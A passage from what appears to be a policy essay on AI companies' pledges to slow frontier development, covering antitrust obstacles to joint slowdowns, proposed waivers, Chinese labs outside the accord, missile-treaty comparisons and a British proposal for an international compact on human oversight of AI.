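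These releases don't prove that the pledges were empty. Developers need months to train and test a model, so a company that slowed its training in September might still release every model it already had in progress. Any effect on releases would appear in 2027. It would be hard to recognise even then, because none of the companies has published the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

### Antitrust law

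American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A company can legally slow down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow, but a court could treat an agreement between several companies to slow down as collusion.

A safety motive might not protect the pledges from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to treat competition itself as unreasonable, even where safety was at stake.

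Antitrust law is most awkward for conditional pledges. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which published newspaper coupons, of inviting its only rival to collude. The accusation was based on a public call with investors in which Valassis's chief executive described how it would end the two companies' price war. A company that announces "we will slow down if they do" is making an offer of the same form. A regulator might well be more lenient when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

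Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver, under which governments would have to permit the companies' safety talks but not take part in them. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. The two positions are compatible, since each company can hire evaluators and write safety cases alone. A joint limit on the pace of development is the part most likely to need the waiver, because courts are usually more tolerant of competitors who set safety standards together than of competitors who limit output.

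Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. An exemption that lets AI companies agree on how slowly to improve their products could protect the kind of behaviour the US government alleged in 1969, when it accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting it. AI companies might slow the work that costs them money and describe the slowdown as a safety measure. They could also agree on standards that only large companies can afford to meet.

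A narrower waiver would meet some of these objections. It could cover exchanges of safety evidence and incident reports, exclude discussion of prices and customers, require an official to be present, and expire after a year or two. A legal limit on the speed of AI development would remove the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not colluding. The case for a waiver is strongest if Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

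An American antitrust waiver would not apply in Europe, where the same companies do business. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. The only guidance it has since written to protect agreements between competitors on standards covers sustainability.

### Labs outside the agreement

No Chinese lab signed the accord, and no American law or waiver could make one slow down. Gan's model gives an idea of how much this raises the risk. Suppose two of the model's three labs are American and adopt the slow pace that is best for all three jointly, while the third is Chinese and stays at full speed. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to about 40%. If the third lab slowed down too, it would fall to 6%.

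The example treats the labs as equals, but in December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American ones. Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and also that companies could coordinate without giving up the American lead. American companies could delay that long and keep their lead only if Chinese labs slowed down as well. Chinese labs might do so without any agreement, if much of their progress comes from copying American models or if export controls keep them short of chips. Otherwise, the American companies could delay by only about three months before losing their lead.

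For this reason Amodei wants to combine talks with China with continued controls on chip exports. He compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, and argues that each side would give up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". But satellites let each side count the other's missile silos, whereas a satellite photo of a data centre can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a successor. The two governments have taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help after an accident but does not restrain anyone.

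Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

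The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could cover labs that the White House accord cannot. But it is still only a proposal, and its four subjects do not include a limit on the speed of development. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If other governments reason the same way, each may delay its own law while waiting for an agreement that none has yet made binding at home.

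A complete halt would go much further than any of these proposals. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely.

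If China and the other major powers joined a halt, and each could check that the others had stopped, the first reason would be much weaker. The second would still count against a long halt, but much less against one of a year or two, which would only delay the benefits. His remaining reason is his confidence that companies can build AI safely, but in the same essay he described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".
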